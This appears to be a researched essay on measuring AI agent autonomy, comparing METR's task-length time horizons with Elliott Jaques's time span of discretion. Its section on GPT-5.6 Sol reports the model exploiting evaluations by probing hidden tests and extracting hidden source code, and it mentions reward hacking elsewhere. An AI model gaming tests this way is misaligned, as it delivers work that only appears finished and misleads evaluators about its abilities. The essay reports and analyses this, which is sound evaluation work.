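# Measuring AI agent autonomy by the discretion a task demands instead of its length

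## What does task length measure, and what is discretion?

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out work in many steps because software called a scaffold connects it to tools such as a command line. Its autonomy is, loosely, how much of that work it can do without a person directing or correcting it. Developers, governments and forecasters want to put a number on autonomy, especially for AI research, because if agents could do that research with little human help, each generation of AI systems might arrive sooner than the last.

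The usual measure of AI agent autonomy comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, defining length as the working time a skilled person needs. From the 1950s on, the psychologist Elliott Jaques and others who studied workplaces tried instead to measure how much a job leaves to the judgment of the person doing it. A trainee and a research director may both work forty hours a week, but those hours don't show how independently each works. It is an open question whether a measure of judgment would track the automation of AI research better than a measure of length does.

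### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length in human time, the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. The paper introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human time at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*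 that tasks usually had about four attempts each. For 29% of the 228 tasks they analysed, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

These professionals know their field but not the particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, compares the professionals to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A two-hour task therefore takes two hours for a competent person who is new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less.

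The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used ran from seconds to about 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and inferring conversion rules from examples and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast by writing custom code for graphics processors.

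METR then gives each task to the agent six times, in independent runs, with limits on running time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores the results. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where an agent gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

Then METR fits a curve. Let *t* be a task's human time and *p* the probability that the agent completes it. The model is

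ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, α reflects how able the agent is, and β reflects how fast its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds as much as going from ten hours to twenty. Setting the left side to zero gives log₂(*t*) = α/β at the 50% horizon.

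Some invented numbers may help. Suppose three engineers complete a task in 40, 64 and 102 minutes and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean of the three successes is 64 minutes, and that becomes the task's human time. Suppose the suite has three more tasks, and an agent attempts each of the four tasks six times:

| Human time | log₂ of the minutes | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
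|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 | 5 | 84% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 4 | 64% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 8 | 2 | 36% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | 1 | 16% |

The best-fitting curve for these results has α = 3.93 and β = 0.561. Dividing α by β gives 7.0, and 2⁷ is 128, so the 50% time horizon is 128 minutes. None of the four tasks takes 128 minutes. The horizon is a point on the curve, so it can fall where the suite has few tasks or none.

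The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, which puts the invented agent's horizon at about 23 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% figure. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The gap matters to anyone who reads a headline figure and needs dependable work.

The "half the time" in a time horizon is also an average over different tasks, some of which the agent can do reliably and some of which it can't do at all. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, it looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

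### The latest estimates

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the best agent of the time, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. The frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a faster rate for the years since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. (News reports that quote "four months" for the old chart are close to this figure, not to the rate since 2019.)

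By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. It had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR added a warning that the suite could not reliably measure above 16 hours.

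The current figures date from November 20, 2026, when METR published its evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's new suite, TH2, has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to the news site The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the leading models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

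A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling in the 2025 paper. The one-week horizon is less certain than the 50-minute horizon of early 2025 because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR also included a few tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing an evaluation good enough for its own researchers to use, and the models did worse on those than the horizon might suggest.

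### Specification and discretion

A task's specification is the goal, method, resources and test of success that its instructions fix in advance. Discretion is the set of choices left to the judgment of whoever does the task, within limits set by others.

Suppose a research team is training a large model, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, jumps every few thousand steps when it should fall fairly smoothly. The lead researcher could say "run these five ablations" and list five repeats of the experiment, each with one ingredient removed or changed. Or the lead could say "find out why training is unstable".

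| | "Run these five ablations" | "Find out why training is unstable" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Five loss curves to set beside the original | An explanation the team can act on |
| Method | The five listed changes, one at a time | Open |
| Resources | 64 processors, divided equally among the runs | Up to 64 processors, to use as seems best |
| Test of success | All five runs finished with the listed settings | None in advance |

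The list of ablations leaves a few small choices, such as what to do if a run crashes, while the open request leaves nearly everything to whoever takes it on. They have to decide which causes to suspect, whether to read through the data before using any computing time, how to interpret conflicting results, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. They might even report that the jumps do no harm and the team should leave them alone, which would be a good answer even though the team hadn't quite asked whether the jumps matter. Research judgment here means choosing questions, methods and conclusions when no quick test shows which choice is right.

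If each version takes a skilled researcher three working days, both have a human time of 24 hours and sit at the same point on METR's horizontal axis. They differ almost entirely in the discretion they demand, which human time does not measure.

Discretion also differs from difficulty. Few programmers could do the eight-hour task of speeding up the trading program well, but the instructions specify the goal (the same behaviour, thirty times faster) and the general method, and a program can check the result. The programmer has real choices about how to write the code, but hardly any about what counts as completing the task. Deciding which of two adequate job candidates to hire, by contrast, takes no rare technical skill and is nearly all discretion.

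Most work falls somewhere between. Kwa and colleagues give a good example of what their tasks leave out. A software package's maintainer, faced with a bug, may use knowledge of the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a more thorough fix. METR normally settles that choice beforehand in a test task, because it wants its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. It has good reasons for this, including fairness to both people and agents. As a result, tasks in the earlier suites could leave a good deal of discretion over method, but little over the goal and almost none over the test of success. How much this matters for unsupervised work is contested.

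### Task and role, capability and authority

A task is a piece of work with a definite end. METR adds that it should not split trivially into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

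A role is a standing position in an organisation. The person in it receives tasks, decides which to do first, often invents some of them, and is responsible for the results. The researcher who gets the request about unstable training has a role, and the request is one task within it. An agent could complete every task the researcher completed last week without filling the role, because someone would still have to choose next week's tasks. METR similarly says of its own figures that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no algorithm can score.

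Human time is a property of a task, a time horizon is a property of an agent relative to a particular suite of tasks, and Jaques's time span of discretion is a property of a role. To apply Jaques's measure to an AI agent, we must first decide what the agent's role is, if it has one.

In everyday use, "autonomy" covers both capability, which is what an agent can do, and authority, which is what it is allowed to decide. People often have one without the other. A gifted junior researcher may know exactly which experiment to run and still need a signature before using the processors, while the person who signs may no longer know the subject well. A laboratory could err by making a capable AI agent ask permission at every step, or by letting a weak one launch expensive training runs without asking.

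A time horizon estimates an agent's capability. It doesn't measure how much a company lets its agents decide. A better model can immediately raise the time horizon without changing the agent's authority, which changes only when a person changes it. Measures from organisational research mostly describe what an organisation expects and permits of whoever holds a role, so they would give the role the same score however capable its holder was. Using them to evaluate agents therefore requires turning a measure of what a role demands into a test of whether an agent can meet that demand.

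### Four times that are easy to confuse

The claim that an agent can work for a week could mean at least four things. Suppose the lead researcher gives an agent the open request about unstable training.

| Time | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | The working time a skilled person would need | 24 hours |
| Running time | How long the agent takes from start to finish | 5 hours |
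| Target completion time | The calendar time the manager allows | 2 weeks |
| Review interval | The time before someone else checks the work and could detect poor judgment | 1 day |

The time horizon measures tasks only by how long they take people. METR states that it does not measure how long current agents can act autonomously, so a horizon of one work week does not mean that an agent was left to work alone for a week, or that it could be. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer steps and can often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up.

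Target completion time depends on the manager's plans as much as on the work. The lead might allow two weeks for three days' work because the processors are busy, or because the answer matters only when the next training run begins. Target completion time also includes time spent waiting and doing other tasks. A phone call that a manager has six months to make has a target completion time of six months and a human time of a few minutes. Jaques based his measure of roles on target completion time, so his "time span" and METR's "time horizon" have little in common except that both are expressed in units of time.

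The review interval depends on the supervisor. If the lead reads the agent's log every morning, a foolish choice can stand for a day at most before someone could catch it, whatever the deadline. The agent in the example needs only five hours, so it may well have made every choice in the task before anyone looks. If the lead checked every hour instead, the agent would have far less time to go wrong unnoticed, though the human time and the deadline would not change.

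### Scales, validity and reliability

A claim such as "autonomy doubled this year" makes sense only if autonomy is measured on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as when a captain outranks a lieutenant but not by any particular amount. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero, so 20 °C is as far above 10 °C as 30 °C is above 20 °C, but it is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Time is a ratio scale, so METR's horizons are too when read as amounts of human work, but they may not be when read as amounts of ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A rating of discretion from "low" to "high" starts out as ordinal, so anyone who reports its growth rate has to show that the scale is more than ordinal.

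Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the construct validity of the time horizon depends on how closely the time a task takes a human follows the task's underlying difficulty for an AI. Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree when they score the same item, for instance when two managers separately judge how much discretion the request about unstable training leaves.

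## How well does task length track what agents can do unsupervised?

### The case for human time

On METR's tasks, human time predicts agents' success quite well. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line relating each task's average success rate across models to the logarithm of its human time, and it accounted for about 83% of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the larger 2026 suite, also call the link strong. Human time need not predict how a machine will do, however. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes on paper and a computer almost no time.

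A likely reason is that longer tasks have more steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Real tasks may not divide into such uniform steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's run-by-run records, leaves open whether short and long tasks begin in comparable ways.

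The pattern also appears outside METR's suite. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer-use tasks. Two annotators per task estimated how long it would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed six of the 25 tasks under 45 minutes, one of the 21 between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the 17 longer ones. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a separate machine-learning benchmark, estimates a time horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling about every five months.

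The long-run trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) adds that METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. The trend also held when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* combines the new estimates with the old ones for earlier models and gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, within 10% of the seven months in the 2025 paper.

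The trend is less certain over short periods and in the future. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in METR's estimates of those times could exaggerate or hide a recent acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four reasonable models to the data. All four fit equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

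### How much the figures move

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), from METR itself, tried about a dozen ways of fitting the success curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This is partly because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which even strong models occasionally fail. Those failures make the fitted curve flatter everywhere. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A measure of ability should not go down when performance improves, although the fall was well inside the confidence interval.

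The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

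The choice of tasks affects a model's horizon more than either problem does, often by a factor of two in each direction. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Barry thinks those scores are legitimate, which suggests that a few tasks that suit a model can change its horizon by hours.

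Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to log human time with a spline, a smooth curve, and required only that it never slope downward. On 228 tasks, the curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To check that the bend was real, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted results for each group from the other four. Their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

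Within the flat stretch, a task's length barely predicts whether an agent will succeed. This may be partly because of how people spent their time. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, cites this as evidence that the human times are too long. Time spent this way would also weaken the link between a task's length and its difficulty for an AI, which reads instructions in moments.

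Today's leading agents are far beyond 30 minutes, so the flat stretch mostly affects how we interpret past progress. It also suggests caution in extrapolating to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight relationship should continue beyond 30 hours, the limit of the suite they studied. Their analysis also assumes that the tasks represent real work, but doesn't test this.

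### Messy tasks and usable results

To check how representative their tasks were, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, features they expected to be more common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. These include a changing environment, a limited resource, a novel situation, real-time coordination, and success criteria that a program can't fully check. They scored each of the longer tasks by how many of the factors it had.

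The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, by the study's estimate. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. Each extra messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that slope continued, the success rate for writing a research paper would be 47 to 96 points below that for an average task of the same length. But the slope was measured on tasks tidier than that, and it could be steeper or shallower for messier ones.

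Success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and the cleaner halves of the tasks. This is good evidence that progress extended beyond the tidiest work, but it doesn't show how capable agents are at messy work at any given time. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Messiness also only partly reflects how much discretion a task demands. Needing quick coordination makes a task messier even if its instructions dictate every move, while an unhurried decision about which hypothesis to pursue may get a low messiness score.

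METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at a different gap, between passing a test and producing something usable. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored the results algorithmically, by running hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions, and holistically, by having people judge whether a maintainer could accept the work. METR had also checked that the public task descriptions contained enough information, so missing context can't explain the agent's failures.

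The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of its work was ready to accept. Even the solutions that passed needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of repairs to fix thin test coverage, poor formatting or low code quality. The sample was small and the model is now old, so these figures don't show how well current agents would do. But the cause of the gap probably remains. Maintainers apply standards that the tests don't check, and an agent working unsupervised has to know or infer them.

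### Other kinds of work

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In mid-2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

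Epoch AI, a research group, pointed out in 2025 that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. That estimate relied on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to thinking time, but even if it is accurate, few people would have concluded from it that those computers could do a day's office work. A horizon measures performance on the kind of tasks in the suite, and anyone who applies it to other work has to argue separately that it carries over.

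In some domains, task length barely predicts success. METR found only a weak link for questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found little relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. More surprisingly, the link also failed to appear in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with their real prices. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Prices also reflect urgency and how hard it is to find someone, so SWE-Lancer is weaker evidence against human time as a predictor than a set of timed jobs would be, but it still gives some reason to doubt that the link holds throughout programming.

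Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The ratios therefore combine errors in that conversion with any real gap between benchmarks and daily research, and are best read as large rather than precise.

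### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more test exploitation than it had seen from any public model on the same scaffold. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts.

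| Treatment of the flagged attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three robust. It concluded from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

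The lowest figure is the most relevant to unsupervised work, since a manager who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests through a shortcut has not received what they asked for. It may understate what Sol could have done, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task properly. If Sol cheated more often on hard tasks, leaving out the attempts where it cheated would make the remaining set easier and raise the estimate. The 270-hour figure counts any attempt that got past the scoring program as a success, whether or not Sol had done what the task asked.

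### How much management would a three-year horizon need?

Even a precise horizon wouldn't show how much supervision an agent needs. Kwa asks what it would mean for an AI to have a three-year horizon. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the same feedback a person would get, or that it can do the whole project without any feedback. Kwa writes that "there is no right answer" because METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange several rounds of messages.

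In practice, doing a long task with supervision is very different from doing it alone. A doctoral student may spend three years on a thesis and meet a supervisor every week. At each meeting the supervisor can steer the student away from a dead end or point out that a result is more interesting than it looked. Someone who could write the same thesis alone has an ability that the student may lack, even though the task's length, measured by how long it takes a human, is the same.

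METR's newer suite, TH2, only partly changes this. According to Newsroom America, METR's own researchers scored the evaluations that models designed for it. With human scorers, a task can leave the agent to judge more of what counts as success than it could with a scoring program. But the researchers graded finished work, and none of the tasks in that account involves a manager who answers questions partway through, so on that description Kwa's question is still unanswered.

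A longer horizon also does not reduce supervision in proportion. Kwa warns that an agent with twice the horizon might need half as many interventions, but that each could take more work because its failures would be more complicated. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Epoch AI roughly extrapolated the curve for the best agent of early 2025 and got a 99% horizon of under a minute, compared with about an hour at 50%. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them, to measure a 99% horizon properly.

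### Does capability have units?

Even if METR solved all of these problems, a rise in a model's horizon from one week to two might not justify saying that the model had become twice as capable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI supports such a statement.

Lewis starts with the example of a school mathematics test. If Alice scores six out of ten and Bob scores four, Alice is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would call her 50% better. The score measures how well each of them answers the questions, which is related to mathematical ability but isn't the same thing. A loose relation is enough to rank people, but we would need an almost exact one to say how far apart they are or how many times better one is. Lewis thinks we have nothing like that for AI.

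Hours have equal units and a true zero, but the time horizon may not measure ability on such a scale. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon, so steady gains on the test produce exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis suggests that this comes from human psychology, since the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a problem gets harder relative to their ability. A child might need weeks with a textbook for something a mathematician does in minutes, but we don't usually conclude that the mathematician is thousands of times more able.

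Treating hours as units of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain was 426 minutes, so by this measure the one upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits this comparison may be unfair, because the estimates are so uncertain near the length of the suite's longest tasks. At an 80% success rate, the same upgrade was only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives the same odd result at both success rates, with narrower confidence intervals.

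Even the apparent acceleration in 2024 could be an artefact of the task set. METR's shortest tasks are single-step software actions from one collection, and most of the longer tasks come from another. If the longer tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the first collection to the second. Lewis notes that this would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry erased its failures on short tasks.

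Nguyen and Fithian's results support part of the argument. Besides time horizons, they estimated a score for each model's general ability on the suite, which they did not convert into hours. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may in effect show ability on its suite, labeled in hours. Lewis would add that even this score has equal units only for the odds of passing such tasks.

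Horizons can still measure human work, which may be all a company needs when deciding what to delegate. Lewis's objection applies when someone concludes that an agent is twice as capable because its tasks are twice as long, or treats a steepening curve of horizons as proof that capability is accelerating.

### What a better suite could mend

METR could fix many of these faults with money and effort. It could time more people on more long tasks, keep every task private, cover other kinds of work, and pay experts to judge whether results are usable. Closing the loopholes that Sol exploited would narrow the gap between its three scores. A harder problem to fix is that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. Kwa says that METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

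Other faults come from using duration at all. One is that how long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR can choose to measure length by contractors' times, and has, but an organisation deciding whether an agent could replace a maintainer needs the maintainers' times.

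Length also depends on what counts as finished. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human times from models' success rates, including the times needed to meet three different standards in the same machine-learning competitions. It estimates that submitting a valid entry takes much less time than beating the median competitor, and that winning a medal mostly takes between four and 64 hours. The request to find out why training is unstable has no standard set in advance, so a researcher who is satisfied after three days and one who keeps going for three weeks may both have done the task.

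METR could add tasks that include a manager, but the result would then depend on how much the manager helped. An agent might have a three-year horizon with weekly advice and a one-month horizon with no advice, and neither figure alone would describe its autonomy. The evaluation would need a second scale for how decisions are divided between the manager and the agent, which more accurate timing can't provide.

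## How are time span of discretion and levels of work measured?

Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst, used time to measure how much of a job its holder has to decide. He developed the measure in the 1950s as a consultant to the Glacier Metal Company, which made metal parts in north London, while trying to settle arguments about pay.

### Pay disputes at Glacier

Glacier, like most industrial firms, had recurring conflicts about how much more one job should pay than another. It set pay by job evaluation, in which an assessor gives each job points for factors such as the qualifications and effort it needs, then converts the total into a wage. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969) tried out Jaques's alternative in several plants around San Francisco Bay for the US Office of Naval Research. In their report, *Measurement of Responsibility*, they write that Glacier's job evaluation worked well enough in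 normal times but tended to fail in critical periods. They add that points schemes suit routine jobs, but from foreman level upwards there is often no standard performance to compare with, speed may be irrelevant, and nobody can judge quality quickly.

*The Practice of Managerial Leadership* (Lee, 2017), a manual whose first five chapters Jaques edited, describes how he came to measure work by time. A group of junior staff asked him for a direct way to measure work, so that pay would depend on what people did and not on their social status and accent. After months of fruitless searching, the group pointed out that pay was quoted over longer periods for higher positions: workers had an hourly or daily rate, the next level up a weekly wage, managers a monthly salary and senior executives an annual one. Jaques then found that the length of the longest assignments in a role seemed to show how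 complex its work was. In 1953 he noticed that people whose roles had the same time span named similar pay as fair, and this felt-fair pay became his main evidence for the measure.

### Prescribed and discretionary work

Jaques divided each job into prescribed and discretionary content. Prescribed content is whatever the person must do to a specification that someone else can objectively check. Discretionary content is the part where no outside control removes the person's choice. Laner and colleagues illustrate this with a foreman who sends a new junior operator to buy a special wrench. The foreman specifies the size, quality and price range, and perhaps the make and the route to the shop. An instruction removes a choice only if someone can check whether the operator followed it. If the foreman can't say exactly which wrench to buy or where to find it, the errand needs judgment, and the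 foreman must send someone more experienced or go in person.

An instruction can look like a specification and still leave the choice open. For example, "Buy a good one" requires the buyer to decide what counts as good.

A broken rule is also easier to detect than slightly poor judgment. Anyone can check whether a janitor made the hourly rounds, but to detect slightly poor judgment, a manager has to compare results with expectations and wait for small shortfalls to add up.

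A task assigned by a manager has four limits, which Jaques's followers shorten to QQT/R: the quantity of output, its quality, the time by which it is due and the resources available. In Lee's example, a manager wants one report in three months, to a standard that both sides understand. The writer has $900 for research expenses and a summer intern to compile the bibliography, and company policy limits the report to 50 pages. Within these limits, the writer decides what to read, what to leave out and how to fit the report around other work.

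Lee insists that a report due in one month is a different task from the same report due in six. A writer with six months might begin by tracking down every possible reference, while a writer with one month would only have time for a cursory review.

### From discretion to a duration

Jaques could not measure the discretion in a job directly. As Laner and colleagues reconstruct his argument, he noted that supervisors and the people they supervise both associate discretion with being left alone, without monitoring or spot checks. If a longer time passes before the supervisor steps in when a job has more discretion, the length of that time can serve as an index of discretion. Laner and colleagues call this link between discretion and time a working hypothesis.

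Time span is therefore a duration, with the advantages that a month means the same to everyone and no one has to rate a job from "low" to "high". But it doesn't measure how many decisions a job involves or how open they are. Even Craddock and Koplowitz, who advocate Jaques's theory and use time span to assess the discretion that a role requires, say in *FAQ about Requisite Organization* that it "is not a type or amount of discretion". Jaques made a bolder claim in 2002, when he called time span a "direct and objective measure" of how big a role is (quoted by Solaas, Kraines and Lindberg in *TimeSpan*).

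Jaques liked to compare time span with the thermometer, according to a consultant in Global RO's *Determining the complexity of a role*, a recorded training session from an association that promotes Jaques's methods. In the seventeenth century, someone put liquid in a narrow tube and found that the column grew longer when things felt hotter. By Jaques's account, it took 50 years for people to believe that a length could measure heat, and far longer for physics to explain why. One trainee objected that two thermometers filled with different liquids might give different readings. Similarly, a time span of six months might involve a lot of discretion in one occupation and very little in another.

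### Two definitions of time span

In *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956), Jaques defined a role's time span as the longest time that marginally poor judgment could continue before a review exposed it. In his *Time-Span Handbook* (1964), he replaced this definition, for most roles, with the target completion time of the role's longest assignment.

The word "marginally" is essential to the 1956 definition because serious mistakes usually come to light quickly. If an air traffic controller puts two planes in the same place, the manager finds out at once. If the controller spaces planes slightly too far apart or too close together, the pattern emerges only over many landings. According to the instructor in Global RO's session, Jaques put the time span of that role at six months.

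"Review" also has a special meaning here. It is the point at which small departures from the expected standard would have added up enough for the manager to notice them, whether or not a meeting is scheduled. Laner and colleagues say that a check in the middle of a task does not count, because managers can judge discretion only from the end result. On this reading, a weekly progress meeting does not change the time span. Advocates are not entirely consistent about this, since Craddock and Koplowitz warn that checking someone's work too closely effectively shortens the time span of the role.

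The 1964 definition rests on the argument that someone with several assignments can neglect the longest one to finish the others on time, and everything will appear to be on schedule until the longest one is due. Global RO's instructor gives the example of a report due in nine months. If the writer hasn't started on a critical chapter after two months, the manager will point this out, but the manager can't judge whether the report fully meets the standard until it is finished. The deadline therefore approximates when marginally poor judgment would show.

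The approximation can be too long or too short. If colleagues start relying on early chapters of the report in the third month, they may discover its weaknesses long before the deadline. Or the report may look excellent on delivery and turn out a year later to have recommended the wrong thing. The 1956 definition would give different time spans in these two cases, while the 1964 definition would give nine months in both.

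Jaques presented the new method as a quicker version of the old one. Laner and colleagues think he changed more than that:

| | 1956 method | 1964 method |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | The manager's account, checked against that of the person in the role | The manager alone |
| What the analyst looks for | Review points for each task | Target completion times |
| Tasks covered | All of them, over at least two complete cycles | Three areas likely to contain the longest task |
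| Result | A range | One figure, from the longest task |

Jaques probably wanted a shortcut because a vice-president's complete cycle of tasks can last five to seven years. But with the shortcut, one overlooked assignment can change the result. In the Handbook's example of a plant manager, the longest tasks take two, three and five years, and all of them involve planning or new equipment. Laner and colleagues found that the tasks of running a plant, which take up most of such a manager's attention, have time spans of 18 months at most. An interviewer who heard only about these operating tasks would record 18 months instead of five years, an error of 70%.

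### Interviewing the manager of a multiple-task role

Most roles above the shop floor are multiple-task roles, in which a person works on several assignments at once and decides how to divide time between them. To measure such a role, an analyst interviews the immediate manager, because only the manager can say how long each assignment is allowed to take.

The person in the role may give a different answer from the manager. Global RO's instructor once interviewed a manager who put a subordinate's longest task at 18 months, but the subordinate said he was working on a three-year project. The instructor went back to the manager, who said he knew about the project but that it wasn't part of the subordinate's job, so the time span remained 18 months. Laner and colleagues nevertheless recommend talking to the subordinate and watching the work, because a manager who hands over a broad area of responsibility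 doesn't know every task in it.

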